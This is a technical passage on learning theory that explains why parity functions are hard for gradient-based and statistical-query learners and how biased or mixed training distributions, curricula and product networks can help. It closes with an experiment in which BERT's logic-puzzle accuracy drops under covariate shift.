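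Because of this equivalence, an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions (ANDs of some of the bits or their negations) would solve a problem in PAC learning that has been open for decades, although parities do have efficient PQ learners. The same difficulty arises in distribution-free TDS learning and in TDS learning of halfspaces. Efficient learners for such classes therefore need assumptions about the training distribution, such as uniform or normally distributed inputs. For halfspaces, Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid these assumptions by using membership queries. Their efficient PQ learner requests labels for inputs it chooses, before the test inputs arrive, and works for any training distribution.

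PQ and TDS learners in general still need a sample of the test inputs before they can return a result. A developer who has to judge a model before such a sample exists must choose a test distribution, or a family of them, such as all distributions with high entropy.

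## Parity: how the input distribution decides whether a function can be learned

Parities show most clearly that the input distribution can decide whether a learner makes any progress. In the *hidden-subset parity problem*, someone secretly picks a subset $S$ of $d$ positions, with all $2^d$ subsets equally likely. The learner receives strings $x$ with their labels $\chi_S(x)$ and has to predict the labels of new strings.

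We first assume that training and test strings are both drawn uniformly at random. There is then no distribution shift, so any difficulty must come from the problem or the learner.

### Solving for the subset

With bits coded as 0 and 1, let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise. The label of $x$ is then $s_1x_1+\dots+s_dx_d$ modulo 2, so every example is a linear equation in the unknowns $s_1,\dots,s_d$. Take three bits, and suppose that 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0:

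$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0 \pmod 2.$$

Adding the equations for 110 and 111 cancels $s_1$ and $s_2$, because $1+1=0$ here, and leaves $s_3=1$. The equation for 011 then gives $s_2=0$, and the one for 110 gives $s_1=1$, so the subset is {1, 3}. Gaussian elimination solves such equations in the same way for any number of bits.

Each wrong parity fits $m$ random examples with probability $2^{-m}$, so the chance that any wrong parity fits them all is below $2^{d-m}$, which is $2^{-d}$ when $m=2d$. For 30 bits, this takes 60 examples and about 55,000 single-bit operations, and the chance of failure is below one in a billion. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, put the requirement lower, at $d$ plus a term of order $\log d$.

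Elimination needs correct labels, since one wrong equation can change the whole solution. No efficient method is known if a fixed share of the labels is wrong. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers believe finding a $k$-bit parity from such data takes time of order $d^{ck}$ for some constant $c$, which is not much better than trying every subset of $k$ bits.

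### What noisy averages reveal

A statistical query learner chooses a function $q(x,y)$ of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of $q$ over the data to within a tolerance $\tau$. It never sees individual examples, so it can't run Gaussian elimination, which has to add them together. Kearns introduced this model in the 1990s to study learning from noisy data.

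Labels are ±1 again from here on. Any query then splits into two parts,

$$q(x,y)=a(x)+y\,b(x),$$

where $a$ is half the sum of $q(x,1)$ and $q(x,-1)$ and $b$ is half their difference. The average of $a$ is the same for every subset $S$. Everything the query reveals about $S$ is in $\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\,b(x)]$, which is the Fourier weight of $b$ on the parity $\chi_S$. Because different parities are uncorrelated on uniform strings, the squares of all $2^d$ weights add up to $\mathbb E[b(x)^2]$, which is at most 1. Averaging over the subsets gives

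$$\frac1{2^d}\sum_S\big(\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\,b(x)]\big)^2=\frac{\mathbb E[b(x)^2]}{2^d}\le 2^{-d}.$$

For $d=30$ the bound is about $10^{-9}$, so the correlation itself is typically at most $3\times10^{-5}$. Detecting a correlation that small by averaging takes about a billion examples, roughly the number of 30-bit strings.

The same sum gives a lower bound on the number of queries. At most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can have a correlation above $\tau$ with $b$, as the squares would otherwise add up to more than 1. If $S$ is any other subset, the average of $a$ is a permissible answer, and the learner can conclude from it only that $S$ isn't one of those $1/\tau^2$. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million subsets. Covering all subsets of 30 positions therefore takes at least 1,074 queries, which is feasible, but covering all subsets of 100 positions takes more than $10^{24}$.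 *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) states that statistical query learners can't do much better here than exhaustive search.

### Gradients are averages too

Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $w$, and let the loss be half the squared difference between output and label. The gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla F_S(w)=\mathbb E\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\chi_S(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big].$$

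Only the last term depends on the hidden subset, and each of its entries is a correlation between the parity and some function of the input. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, conclude that for a random subset the gradient varies very little around its mean $\bar g(w)$:

$$\mathbb E_S\big\|\nabla F_S(w)-\bar g(w)\big\|^2\le\frac{G(w)^2}{2^d},$$

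where $G(w)^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $\nabla p_w(x)$. The bound holds at every $w$ and for every differentiable architecture, so a deeper or wider network helps only if it makes $G$ exponentially large. At 100 bits, the gradients for different subsets typically differ from their mean by less than $10^{-15}\,G$. Rounding in ordinary single-precision arithmetic causes relative errors of around $10^{-7}$.

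Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units on random parities. The network was large enough to represent any parity, since $3d/2$ units are sufficient. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as $d$ grew, and around $d=30$ the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a similar bound when the inputs are real numbers rather than bits and come from a smooth distribution like the normal one. The function to be learned is a periodic function of a weighted sum, such as $\cos(v\cdot x)$ with a hidden vector $v$. The variance of the gradient is then exponentially small in the dimension and in the length of $v$.

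### Exceptions to the bound

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that a specially built network can learn parities in polynomial time by SGD on one example at a time, starting from weights that don't depend on the hidden subset. The results above are sometimes shortened to the claim that no architecture trained by gradients can learn parities, which is therefore false as a theorem.

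The bound applies to averaged gradients, but the gradient on a single example can reveal that example. For a linear model, this gradient is a multiple of the input $x$. An update can therefore store the example in the weights, and Abbe and Sandon design the network so that its updates run an ordinary learning algorithm on the stored examples. The construction works for anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no obvious practical reason to use it instead of running that algorithm directly.

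For noisy gradients averaged over a batch of $m$ fresh examples, Abbe and Sandon prove a limit:

$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac12+\frac J\sigma\Big(\frac1m+C\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise added to the weights at each step, and $J$ is the total length of the average steps that the network would take if the labels were random. $C$ is the mean squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is $2^{-d}$ for parities. With $m=1$ the bracket exceeds 1 and the formula may rule out nothing. With full averages and large $d$, a polynomial-size network can't reach even $\tfrac12+2^{-d/10}$ accuracy in fewer than $2^{d/10}$ steps. This holds provided the noise variance is at least $2^{-d/10}$ and neither the learning rate nor the derivatives exceed $2^{d/10}$. Noise that small would have no effect on the labels, so elimination would still work.

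*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that statistical query bounds like this one guarantee only that some parity is hard for each algorithm. They don't explain why a fixed parity, such as the parity of all $d$ bits, is hard in practice. A single query is enough to check for that parity.

Symmetry closes part of this gap. Random initial weights are drawn the same way for every position, so all subsets of a given size are equally hard for the network to learn. The bound for a random subset of 15 positions out of 30 therefore applies to each of the 155 million such subsets. But there is only one subset of size 30, so symmetry doesn't help in that case.

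In an experiment in Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper, the inputs were images of a 13 × 13 grid with each square black or white at random, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new images from the same distribution. Gaussian elimination needs far fewer than 1,000 examples to learn a parity on 169 bits.

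For the parity of all bits, the outcome can depend on the initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, start a two-layer ReLU network with hidden weights that are each +1 or −1 at random. The weighted sum $w\cdot x$ that reaches a hidden unit is then the number of positions where $w$ and $x$ match minus the number where they don't, so

$$\prod_{i=1}^d x_i=(-1)^{(d-w\cdot x)/2}\,\prod_{i=1}^d w_i .$$

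Each hidden unit's sum already determines the label. With about $d^4$ hidden units, one step of full gradient descent on the output weights is enough for perfect accuracy.

Normally distributed initial weights break this link between the sum and the number of mismatches. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, with such weights, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss does no better than guessing after polynomially many steps, for any parity of at least half the bits. If normal noise is added to ±1 weights instead, the full parity can still be learned when the noise is of size about $1/d$, but not when it is a large enough constant. They do not determine what happens between these two noise levels.

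Parities on a few bits are much easier to learn. There are only 4,060 subsets of three positions out of 30, so the mean squared correlation can be as high as 1/4,060. Ordinary two-layer networks learn $k$-bit parities from roughly $d^{\,k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

Edelman and colleagues express the limit as a trade-off. For a network with $r$ parameters, $T$ training steps and gradients accurate to within $\tau$, if

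$$\frac{rT}{\tau^2\delta}\le\frac12\binom dk,$$

then for some $k$-bit parity, training is independent of the target with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The output's partial derivatives must be at most 1, and the gradient errors may be adversarial.) Take 10,000 parameters, 10,000 steps, a precision of 0.01 and $\delta=\tfrac12$. The left side is $2\times10^{12}$. For 10 bits out of 100 the right side is about $9\times10^{12}$, so some such parity defeats this network at least half the time. For 3 bits out of 100 it is about 81,000, and the bound is no obstacle.

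More data can make up for a smaller network, and vice versa. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, wider networks needed fewer examples. Each hidden unit starts from different random weights, so a wide layer is more likely to contain one that quickly picks out the relevant bits.

It is unclear how much this affects practical tasks. Abbe and Sandon doubt that typical labels for images or sounds behave like parities. The object in a photograph correlates with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network can pick up on that pixel, which gives training a starting point.

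### Little data is enough for a Bayesian learner

The difficulty so far has been computational, since 60 examples determine a 30-bit parity. A Bayesian neural network avoids this in theory, because it averages over all the weight settings that fit the data instead of searching for one.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask which functions such a learner finds from a reasonable number of uniform examples. They measure the complexity of a target by the probability that a network of width $N$ with random weights has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on it. This probability falls like $e^{-Ns}$ as $N$ grows. They call the rate $s$ the *reduced entropy*, and it serves as a description length, in nats per neuron.

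Their theorem covers networks of fixed depth whose output is an average over the last hidden layer. Up to polynomial factors, the infinitely wide Bayesian learner needs only polynomially many examples to learn a target if and only if a polynomial-size network can compute it. The learner thus has a *circuit prior*, a preference for functions with small circuits. Small networks can compute parities, so this learner needs only polynomially many examples to learn them. In a different infinite-width limit, where the network behaves like a fixed kernel method (linear regression on features that never change), learning parities provably takes more than polynomially many examples.

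The proof goes in both directions. From an infinitely wide learned network, Vaintrob and Hänni select polynomially many neurons that reproduce its output on *every* input, so the small network behaves like the infinite one under any test distribution. However, both networks are close to the target only on average over uniform strings. In the other direction, they imitate a small network inside a wide one by making many slightly noisy copies of each neuron. Because there are few neurons to copy, such wide networks have an appreciable prior probability, and the reduced entropy is low.

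Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that training finds the Bayesian answer. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, which announced an earlier version of the result, discusses the parity of 1,000 bits, a function with a circuit of about 2,000 gates. According to that discussion, Bayesian learning can find the function but gradient descent can't.

Extra labels can make up for some of this difference. In a version "with advice" from the same discussion, the network must also output the parities of pairs of bits, then of groups of four, and so on. No impossibility result covers that version, and ordinary training reportedly succeeds at it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found something similar with tuples of images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. When the tuples were long enough, training on that label alone made no progress, even after 20,000 steps.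 Networks also trained to predict the slope of each line needed at most 2,500 steps.

### What concentrated inputs do to the bound

The calculation for noisy averages extends to any training distribution $D$. Write the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs $x$ and $x'$. If these differ at some position, then adding that position to $S$ or removing it flips the sign of $\chi_S(x)\chi_S(x')$, so the average of this product over all subsets is 0. If they are equal, it is 1. Hence

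$$\frac1{2^d}\sum_S\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[\chi_S(x)\,b(x)]\big)^2=\sum_x D(x)^2\,b(x)^2\le\sum_x D(x)^2 .$$

The right side is the probability that two independent training inputs coincide. It equals $2^{-H_2(D)}$, where $H_2$ is the Rényi entropy with $\alpha=2$, measured in bits. So each bit of this entropy that the training distribution loses doubles the limit on what an average can reveal. For uniform 20-bit strings the limit is about one in a million, and for copied strings it is 1/1,024.

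Copied strings are an example of a *linear subset*. A linear subset with $r$ dimensions consists of all $2^r$ sums, modulo 2, of $r$ chosen strings, none of which is a sum of others. A parity's labels on the chosen strings determine its labels on the rest, so the $2^d$ parities give only $2^r$ different functions on this subset, each shared by $2^{d-r}$ parities.

With $d=100$ and $r=10$, only 1,024 functions remain. A learner that receives only averages can check them one by one, because when inputs are uniform over the subset, the correct function has a correlation of 1 with the labels and all the others have a correlation of 0. This takes about a thousand queries, compared with more than $10^{24}$ on uniform strings.

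However, the learner has found only which group of $2^{90}$ parities contains the target, and all the others in the group are wrong on half of all uniform strings. Fitting has become easy because the data no longer distinguish most of the parities. (Not all biased inputs have this cost, and some help a network to recover the parity itself.)

### Training on strings with one set bit

Suppose every training input has exactly one set bit, in a random position. On 20 bits there are only 20 such strings, so the input distribution has an entropy of 4.3 bits. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the label of the string with bit $i$ set is $s_i$, which shows directly whether bit $i$ is in the hidden subset. About 150 random draws include all 20 strings with 99% probability. A learner restricted to parities then identifies the target exactly and has zero risk under every test distribution.

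A linear rule also fits. It gives weight 1 to the positions in $S$ and 0 to the others, and predicts 1 when the weighted sum exceeds ½. Gradient descent on a linear model without a constant term finds these weights easily, because each training string involves only one of them. The 20 strings span the whole space, so no weight keeps its initial value, unlike when the inputs were confined to a subspace.

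On arbitrary strings, this rule predicts 1 whenever *any* bit in $S$ is set. It is right if the number of set bits in $S$ is odd, which is true of half of all strings, and also if that number is zero. For a parity of $k$ bits, its accuracy on uniform strings is therefore

$$\frac12+2^{-k},$$

or 62.5% for $k=3$ and 50.1% for $k=10$. Held-out strings with one set bit would never expose the error. A single string with exactly two set bits in $S$ would, since the correct label is 0 and the rule predicts 1.

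For 20 bits, the three training distributions compare as follows:

| Training inputs | Entropy | Parities the data can tell apart | Limit on the mean squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Copied | 10 bits | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| One set bit | 4.3 bits | 1,048,576 | 1/20 |

The distribution over strings with one set bit has the lowest entropy of the three, yet it distinguishes as many parities as the uniform distribution. The linear learner's failure therefore comes from the functions it can represent, or from its bias among those that fit the data, rather than from missing information about the subset or a weak gradient. A network biased towards low-degree functions could fail in the same way even though it can represent the parity.

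Changing the architecture and nothing else corrects the error. Let the network output

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}(1-2s_ix_i),$$

with bits coded as 0 and 1, labels as ±1, and each $s_i$ now an adjustable weight that starts at ½. On a string whose only set bit is bit $i$, the output is $1-2s_i$. Gradient descent on the squared loss moves $s_i$ to 1 if the label is −1 and to 0 if it is +1. After training, the product equals $\chi_S$ on every string, so the accuracy on uniform strings is 100%.

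The same network would learn very slowly from uniform strings. At its starting point, every set bit contributes a factor of 0, so a string with two or more set bits gives a gradient of zero, as does the string with none. Only strings with one set bit affect the first step, and they make up one in 52,000 of the uniform strings on 20 bits. *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* also reports that networks built from products can learn parities on many bits, and connects the architecture's inductive bias with the sparsity of the data.

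## When biased training data helps on the uniform distribution

Strings with one set bit reveal which positions a parity depends on, but much less extreme data can also reveal them, as long as every bit favours one of its two values. Suppose the $d$ bits of a training string are independent and equal to ±1, each with mean $m$. For $m=0.9$, a bit is +1 with probability 95%. Every string is then possible, unlike with copied data. The target is the parity $\chi_S$ of the $k$ positions in $S$, and the test strings are uniform.

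The mean of a product of independent bits is the product of their means, so $\chi_S$ has mean $m^k$. Multiplying $\chi_S$ by $x_i$ cancels a factor if $i$ is in $S$, which leaves $k-1$ factors, and otherwise adds one, which makes $k+1$. Subtracting the product of the two means, $m^k\cdot m$, gives the covariance of a bit with the label:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\chi_S,x_i)=\begin{cases}m^{k-1}(1-m^2)&\text{if } i\in S,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

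To find the subset, a learner that knows $m$ and $k$ can average $\chi_S(x)\,(x_i-m)$ over its examples for each position $i$, and keep the positions where the average is more than half of $m^{k-1}(1-m^2)$. The table applies this method to a parity of 10 bits out of 100. The last column gives a number of examples that is enough to find the right subset with 99% probability, by Bernstein's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average).

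| Mean $m$ | Entropy per bit | Covariance of a relevant bit | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 1 | 0 | none would |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.000000001 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.0015 | 26 million |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.074 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 6,000 |

The covariance is largest at $m=\sqrt{(k-1)/(k+1)}$, which is about 0.905 for $k=10$. It shrinks toward zero with less bias, and with more bias the relevant bits rarely vary.

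Once the learner has the subset, it outputs the parity over it, which is correct on every string, including those drawn from the uniform distribution. The density-ratio bound on test risk is useless here because, at $m=0.9$, the string of 100 −1s is $10^{100}$ times as likely under the uniform distribution as in training. The learner succeeds because it considers only parities, and the training data are enough to identify the right one.

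Unlike Gaussian elimination, the method also tolerates wrong labels. If each label is flipped with probability $\eta$, every covariance is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, so 10% noise lowers a covariance of 0.074 to 0.059.

### Why an ordinary network also needs uniform strings

Gradient descent on a network can use the same signal. Write each bit as $x_i=m+z_i$, where $z_i$ has mean zero. A parity of three bits becomes

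$$x_1x_2x_3=m^3+m^2(z_1+z_2+z_3)+m(z_1z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_3)+z_1z_2z_3 .$$

On uniform inputs, $m=0$ and only the last term remains. With a bias, gradient descent can start from the single-bit terms. In their work on withheld strings, Abbe and colleagues describe the bias as turning a single product into a *staircase*, and they cite evidence that staircases take far fewer examples to learn than single products of the same degree.

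Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved an early result of this kind for a two-layer network. Half of their training strings are drawn uniformly. In the other half, all the relevant bits have the same value, so when the number of relevant bits is odd, each one equals the label. The first gradient step therefore gives large weights to the relevant bits and near-zero weights to the others. Many hidden units then respond only to the sum of the relevant bits, and the output layer can combine these units to compute the parity. However, this training distribution depends on the target, and the relevant bits can be identified even without labels because they agree unusually often.

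Independent biased bits don't have this problem, but they aren't enough for an ordinary network. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain that strongly biased data contain almost no strings with about as many −1s as +1s, while nearly all uniform strings are like this. Nothing makes a fully connected network that isn't built to compute parities continue the alternation between odd and even correctly on those strings. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by attaching a fixed parity-computing module to a linear predictor.

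Cornacchia and Mossel's remedy is a *curriculum*, a planned order of training data. The network trains first on biased strings, which identify the relevant bits, and then on uniform ones. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, prove that the order can matter even when the data are the same. Their data mix sparse and dense strings. A two-layer network trained with noisy gradient descent can learn parities of sufficiently high degree if it trains on the sparse strings first. In some regimes, no fully connected network, even a larger one, can learn them in the same number of steps from unordered examples.

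### One mixture for every parity

Medvedev and colleagues argue that the overall training distribution matters more than the order of the data. This is compatible with the curriculum result, which concerns the number of steps. They attribute much of the progress in machine learning practice to finding better training distributions for much the same algorithms. Pérez-Guijarro also finds that training on the test distribution isn't always best, even with a learner designed for that distribution. A class can be learnable from some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions coincide.

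For parities, Medvedev and colleagues draw half the training strings uniformly and half from a biased distribution in which each bit is −1 with probability $1/d$. The same mixture works for every parity and every test distribution. Their simplest algorithm estimates each bit's correlation with the label and keeps the bits above the midpoint between the smallest and largest estimates. For a parity of 25 bits out of 50 without label noise, relevant bits have a correlation of 0.188 and the others 0.173. The number of examples grows like

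$$\frac{d^2\log(2d/\varepsilon)}{(1-2\eta)^2},$$

and the running time is larger by a factor of $d$. For parities of two or more bits, the uniform half adds nothing to the correlations, so this algorithm could do without it.

Medvedev and colleagues used SGD to train an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on fresh batches of 64 strings for up to a million steps. The target was again a parity of 25 bits out of 50, with 0%, 2% or 5% of the labels flipped. They compared training on the biased distribution (about 7 bits of entropy), the mixture (about 29.5 bits) and the uniform distribution (50 bits). The network performed well on uniform strings only when it was trained on the mixture.

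Counting the −1s helps explain why training only on biased data fails. Only 1.3% of biased strings have more than two −1s among the 25 relevant bits, while all but about 1 in 100,000 uniform strings do. The biased half of the mixture shows which bits matter, and the uniform half provides labelled examples with the counts of −1s that occur in testing.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simplified form of gradient descent, which takes one step on the first layer, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero, and then trains only the second layer. The initial settings depend on the number of relevant bits. They replace the uniform half of the data with strings in which every total number of −1s is equally likely, so that even strings that are rare under the uniform distribution get enough training. The proof requires on the order of $d^9$ examples. At 50 bits,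 $d^9$ is about $2\times10^{15}$, whereas each run of the experiment used at most 64 million examples.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) connects its work on noisy parities to these results. It reports that training on a mix of answers of different lengths can also act as a positive distribution shift.

### Other classes and the link to queries

A *$k$-junta* is any function that depends on at most $k$ of the $d$ bits. A *decision tree* tests one bit after another and gives an answer at the end of each branch, and a *DNF formula* is an OR of ANDs. Researchers believe all three classes are hard to learn when the training and test distributions must be the same. Medvedev and colleagues summarise how a well-chosen training distribution can help.

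| Class | Training distribution that suffices for some efficient algorithm | Gradient descent on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Parities | One distribution for all targets | Proved for a simplified procedure, confirmed by experiment |
| $k$-juntas | One distribution for all targets | Proved for a randomly drawn distribution, confirmed by experiment |
| Decision trees of depth about $\log d$ | Randomly drawn, independent of the target | Open |
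| DNF formulas, uniform test | Randomly drawn, independent of the target | Open |
| Circuits of polynomial size | Only one that depends on the target | Proved only for a specially built network |

Learning a junta on $k$ bits takes time polynomial in $2^k$. No method can avoid this dependence on $2^k$, because the junta can have any of $2^{2^k}$ truth tables.

The results for trees and formulas come from the equivalence with learners that choose all their queries in advance. Parities illustrate the connection. A learner that can ask for labels can identify the parity's subset by querying each string with a single −1. The biased half of the parity mixture supplies such strings by chance. At 50 bits, 37% of its strings have exactly one −1 and another 36% have none. A learner with a fixed list of queries can also handle label noise by drawing enough examples to see each query many times and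 taking the majority label.

Learners that choose each query based on earlier answers can do more than learners with a fixed list of queries, at least for some artificial classes. The question is open for natural classes. For example, adaptive queries are enough to learn finite automata (machines that read a string bit by bit with limited memory), but nobody seems to know whether a fixed list is enough.

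### Random biases

A single bias for all bits works for parities, but other functions can have zero covariance with every bit under it. For example, the real-valued function $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)(x_3-0.5)$ does when every bit has mean 0.5. Such functions exist for any fixed set of means. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) avoids this problem by drawing a separate mean $\mu_i$ for each bit uniformly at random between $-r$ and $r$.

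The covariance of a relevant bit $x_j$ with a function $f$ on $k$ bits is then

$$(1-\mu_j^2)\sum_{T\not\ni j}\hat f(T\cup\{j\})\prod_{i\in T}\mu_i ,$$

where $\hat f$ stands for the Fourier weights on uniform inputs. The sum is a polynomial in the means of the other relevant bits. If $f$ depends on $x_j$ at all, at least one of its coefficients is non-zero, so the polynomial vanishes only for exceptional choices of the means. Cornacchia and colleagues prove the stronger statement that, for fixed $k$ and $r$, the covariance is unlikely to be even close to zero. In the worst case, though, its typical size shrinks like $r^{k-1}$.

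As a result, a two-layer ReLU network can learn any function of $k$ bits from about $d^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$ and $r$. The hardest functions need about $d^{k-1}$ examples when the inputs are uniform. For 6 relevant bits out of 100, $d^2$ is $10^4$ and $d^{k-1}$ is $10^{10}$. The proof uses a simplified training procedure, as in the result on parities, and assumes that the test strings have the same biases as the training strings.

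Medvedev and colleagues extend the result to uniform test strings by making half the training data uniform. With noisy labels, however, they can guarantee an error only within a constant factor of the noise rate, and the constant depends on $k$. They tested the approach on 50-bit strings, using the parity of seven bits multiplied by the AND of two others. Training on the mixture was much faster than training on uniform strings alone. With a smaller function of the same type, the advantage grew with string length.

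Small biases can already help. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units on

$$f(x)=x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$$

and varied $r$ from 0 to 0.5. On uniform strings, the network quickly learned the term $x_1$, and then its error stayed almost flat for a long time. As $r$ increased, this plateau gradually disappeared. At $r=0.5$ the bits still have an average entropy of 0.94, so the data are only slightly more concentrated than uniform ones. The time needed also grew more slowly with the length of the string, which ranged from 50 to 175 bits.

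With real-valued inputs, a bias can help without reducing entropy. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and the label is $f(w\cdot x)$ for an unknown unit vector $w$. For $f(z)=z^3-3z$, the label is uncorrelated with $z=w\cdot x$, because $\mathbb E[z^4]-3\,\mathbb E[z^2]=3-3=0$. If the mean of $z$ moves to $\mu$, their covariance becomes $3\mu^2$, which is 0.75 for a shift of ½. Shifting a normal distribution does not change its entropy, so the benefit comes from the inputs being off-centre. For bits, moving the mean off centre also reduces the entropy.

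Cornacchia and colleagues prove that such a random shift makes a broad class of functions $f$ about as easy to learn as a linear one. If $f$ is known, their method recovers $w$ from about $d\ln^2 d$ examples with probability just below ½. The probability can't exceed ½ because the random starting direction is equally likely to point towards $w$ or away from it. The method uses shifted inputs only to roughly estimate the direction, then switches to centred ones, much like the curriculum for parities. If $f$ is unknown, about $d^2\log d$ examples are enough to find the direction.

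### Sparse bits and product networks

The product network from the previous section does not need uniform strings for training. *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* (Larue, Dufrène and colleagues, 2026) studies it on $d$ independent 0/1 bits, each equal to 1 with probability at most $1/d$. When the probability is exactly $1/d$, this is the biased half of the mixture for parities in different notation.

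A plain product of terms $w_ix_i$ becomes 0 as soon as one weight is 0, so it can't leave out irrelevant bits. The factors $1-2w_ix_i$ avoid this, because each equals 1 when its weight is 0. If no string has more than one set bit, each example involves at most one weight and the loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Independent sparse bits meet this condition only approximately. At a probability of $1/d$ per bit, about 37% of long strings have exactly one set bit, 37% have none, and 26% have two or more. Larue and colleagues model the weights as normally distributed and prove that they still converge to a bounded interval if the learning rate is small enough.

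Their experiments use strings of up to 100,000 bits. They find that training effort grows polynomially with the number of bits and depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the probability of a set bit. At 100,000 bits, a training string with one set bit on average has about 18 bits of entropy, compared with 100,000 for a uniform string. Even so, there is a 99% probability that about 4.4 million draws will include every bit set on its own at least once, and these examples determine the parity completely.

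A linear learner can still fit the same data without learning the parity, even though some strings now have several set bits. For a parity of 10 bits out of 100, with each bit set 1% of the time, the linear rule from the one-set-bit example is right on 99.6% of the training strings, because two relevant bits are rarely set together. On uniform strings, the rule is still barely better than chance.

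Sparse data of this kind occur naturally in error-correcting codes. A decoder checks the parity of small groups of received bits. Because the code is linear, engineers can train the decoder on the all-zero message with a few random errors, and the result holds for all other messages. In a 5G code that Larue and colleagues give as an example, each check covers about ten bits, so even if one bit in ten is wrong, a check includes only about one wrong bit on average.

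### What separates helpful from harmful concentration

The training data have to distinguish the target from every other function the learner considers. They can do this if the training distribution gives every input positive probability, or if the class is restricted enough that fewer inputs suffice. For example, strings with exactly one set bit are enough to distinguish any parity from all the others.

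The learner also needs a signal it can detect, and uniform strings don't provide one for parities. Adding a bias to copied strings provides a signal but doesn't single out the target. Suppose the first ten bits have mean 0.9 and the last ten copy them, with $x_1x_2x_3$ as the target. Bits 1, 2 and 3 each have a covariance of 0.15 with the label, and so do bits 11, 12 and 13. A learner that keeps every bit with a strong signal returns the parity of all six, which is +1 on every copied string, so it is wrong on some of the training data. A learner that keeps one bit from each pair fits the training data perfectly, but there are eight ways to choose those bits, and all fit equally well.

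Finally, of all the functions that fit the biased data, the learner has to arrive at the target. A product network does this from biased strings alone, but a ReLU network also needs uniform strings to correct its outputs on strings with more −1s. Nobody has a general rule for how many uniform strings a given network needs.

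## Evidence from trained networks and language models

Parities are an extreme case, but a language model can also fail to generalise on a more ordinary task. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) drew examples of the same elementary logic task in two different ways. A model with nearly perfect accuracy on examples drawn one way was wrong on more than 40% of the harder examples among those drawn the other way.

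### One logic task, two kinds of examples

Each puzzle consists of facts, if-then rules and a query. For example, if Alice is kind and calm, anyone kind and calm is wise, and anyone wise is rich, then the query "Alice is rich" follows in two steps, so its label is "true" and the puzzle has a *reasoning depth* of 2. A query that doesn't follow is labelled "false". The puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, with depths from 0 to 6. A simple procedure solves them all by adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions already hold, and repeating until nothing new appears.

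The model was BERT, a 2018 Transformer that was then a standard starting point for language tasks. Zhang and colleagues first set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that it carries out this procedure, one step per layer. This version solves every puzzle up to depth 10, so the network can represent the correct function.

They then trained BERT on examples in the usual way. One sampling method, which can be called *rule-first*, chose the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, drew facts and rules to match, and worked out whether the query follows from them. The other, *label-first*, decided at random which adjectives would be true, and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method can produce every possible puzzle, and a puzzle's correct label doesn't depend on which method produced it. Training on puzzles from one method and testing on puzzles from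 the other is therefore pure covariate shift, with no test puzzle outside the training support.

Each data set had 80,000 puzzles of every depth. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out puzzles.

| Training | Test | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
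| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The model trained on rule-first puzzles still does well on shallow label-first puzzles but gets worse with depth. The model trained on label-first puzzles already fails on rule-first puzzles at depth 1, with 66.9% accuracy.

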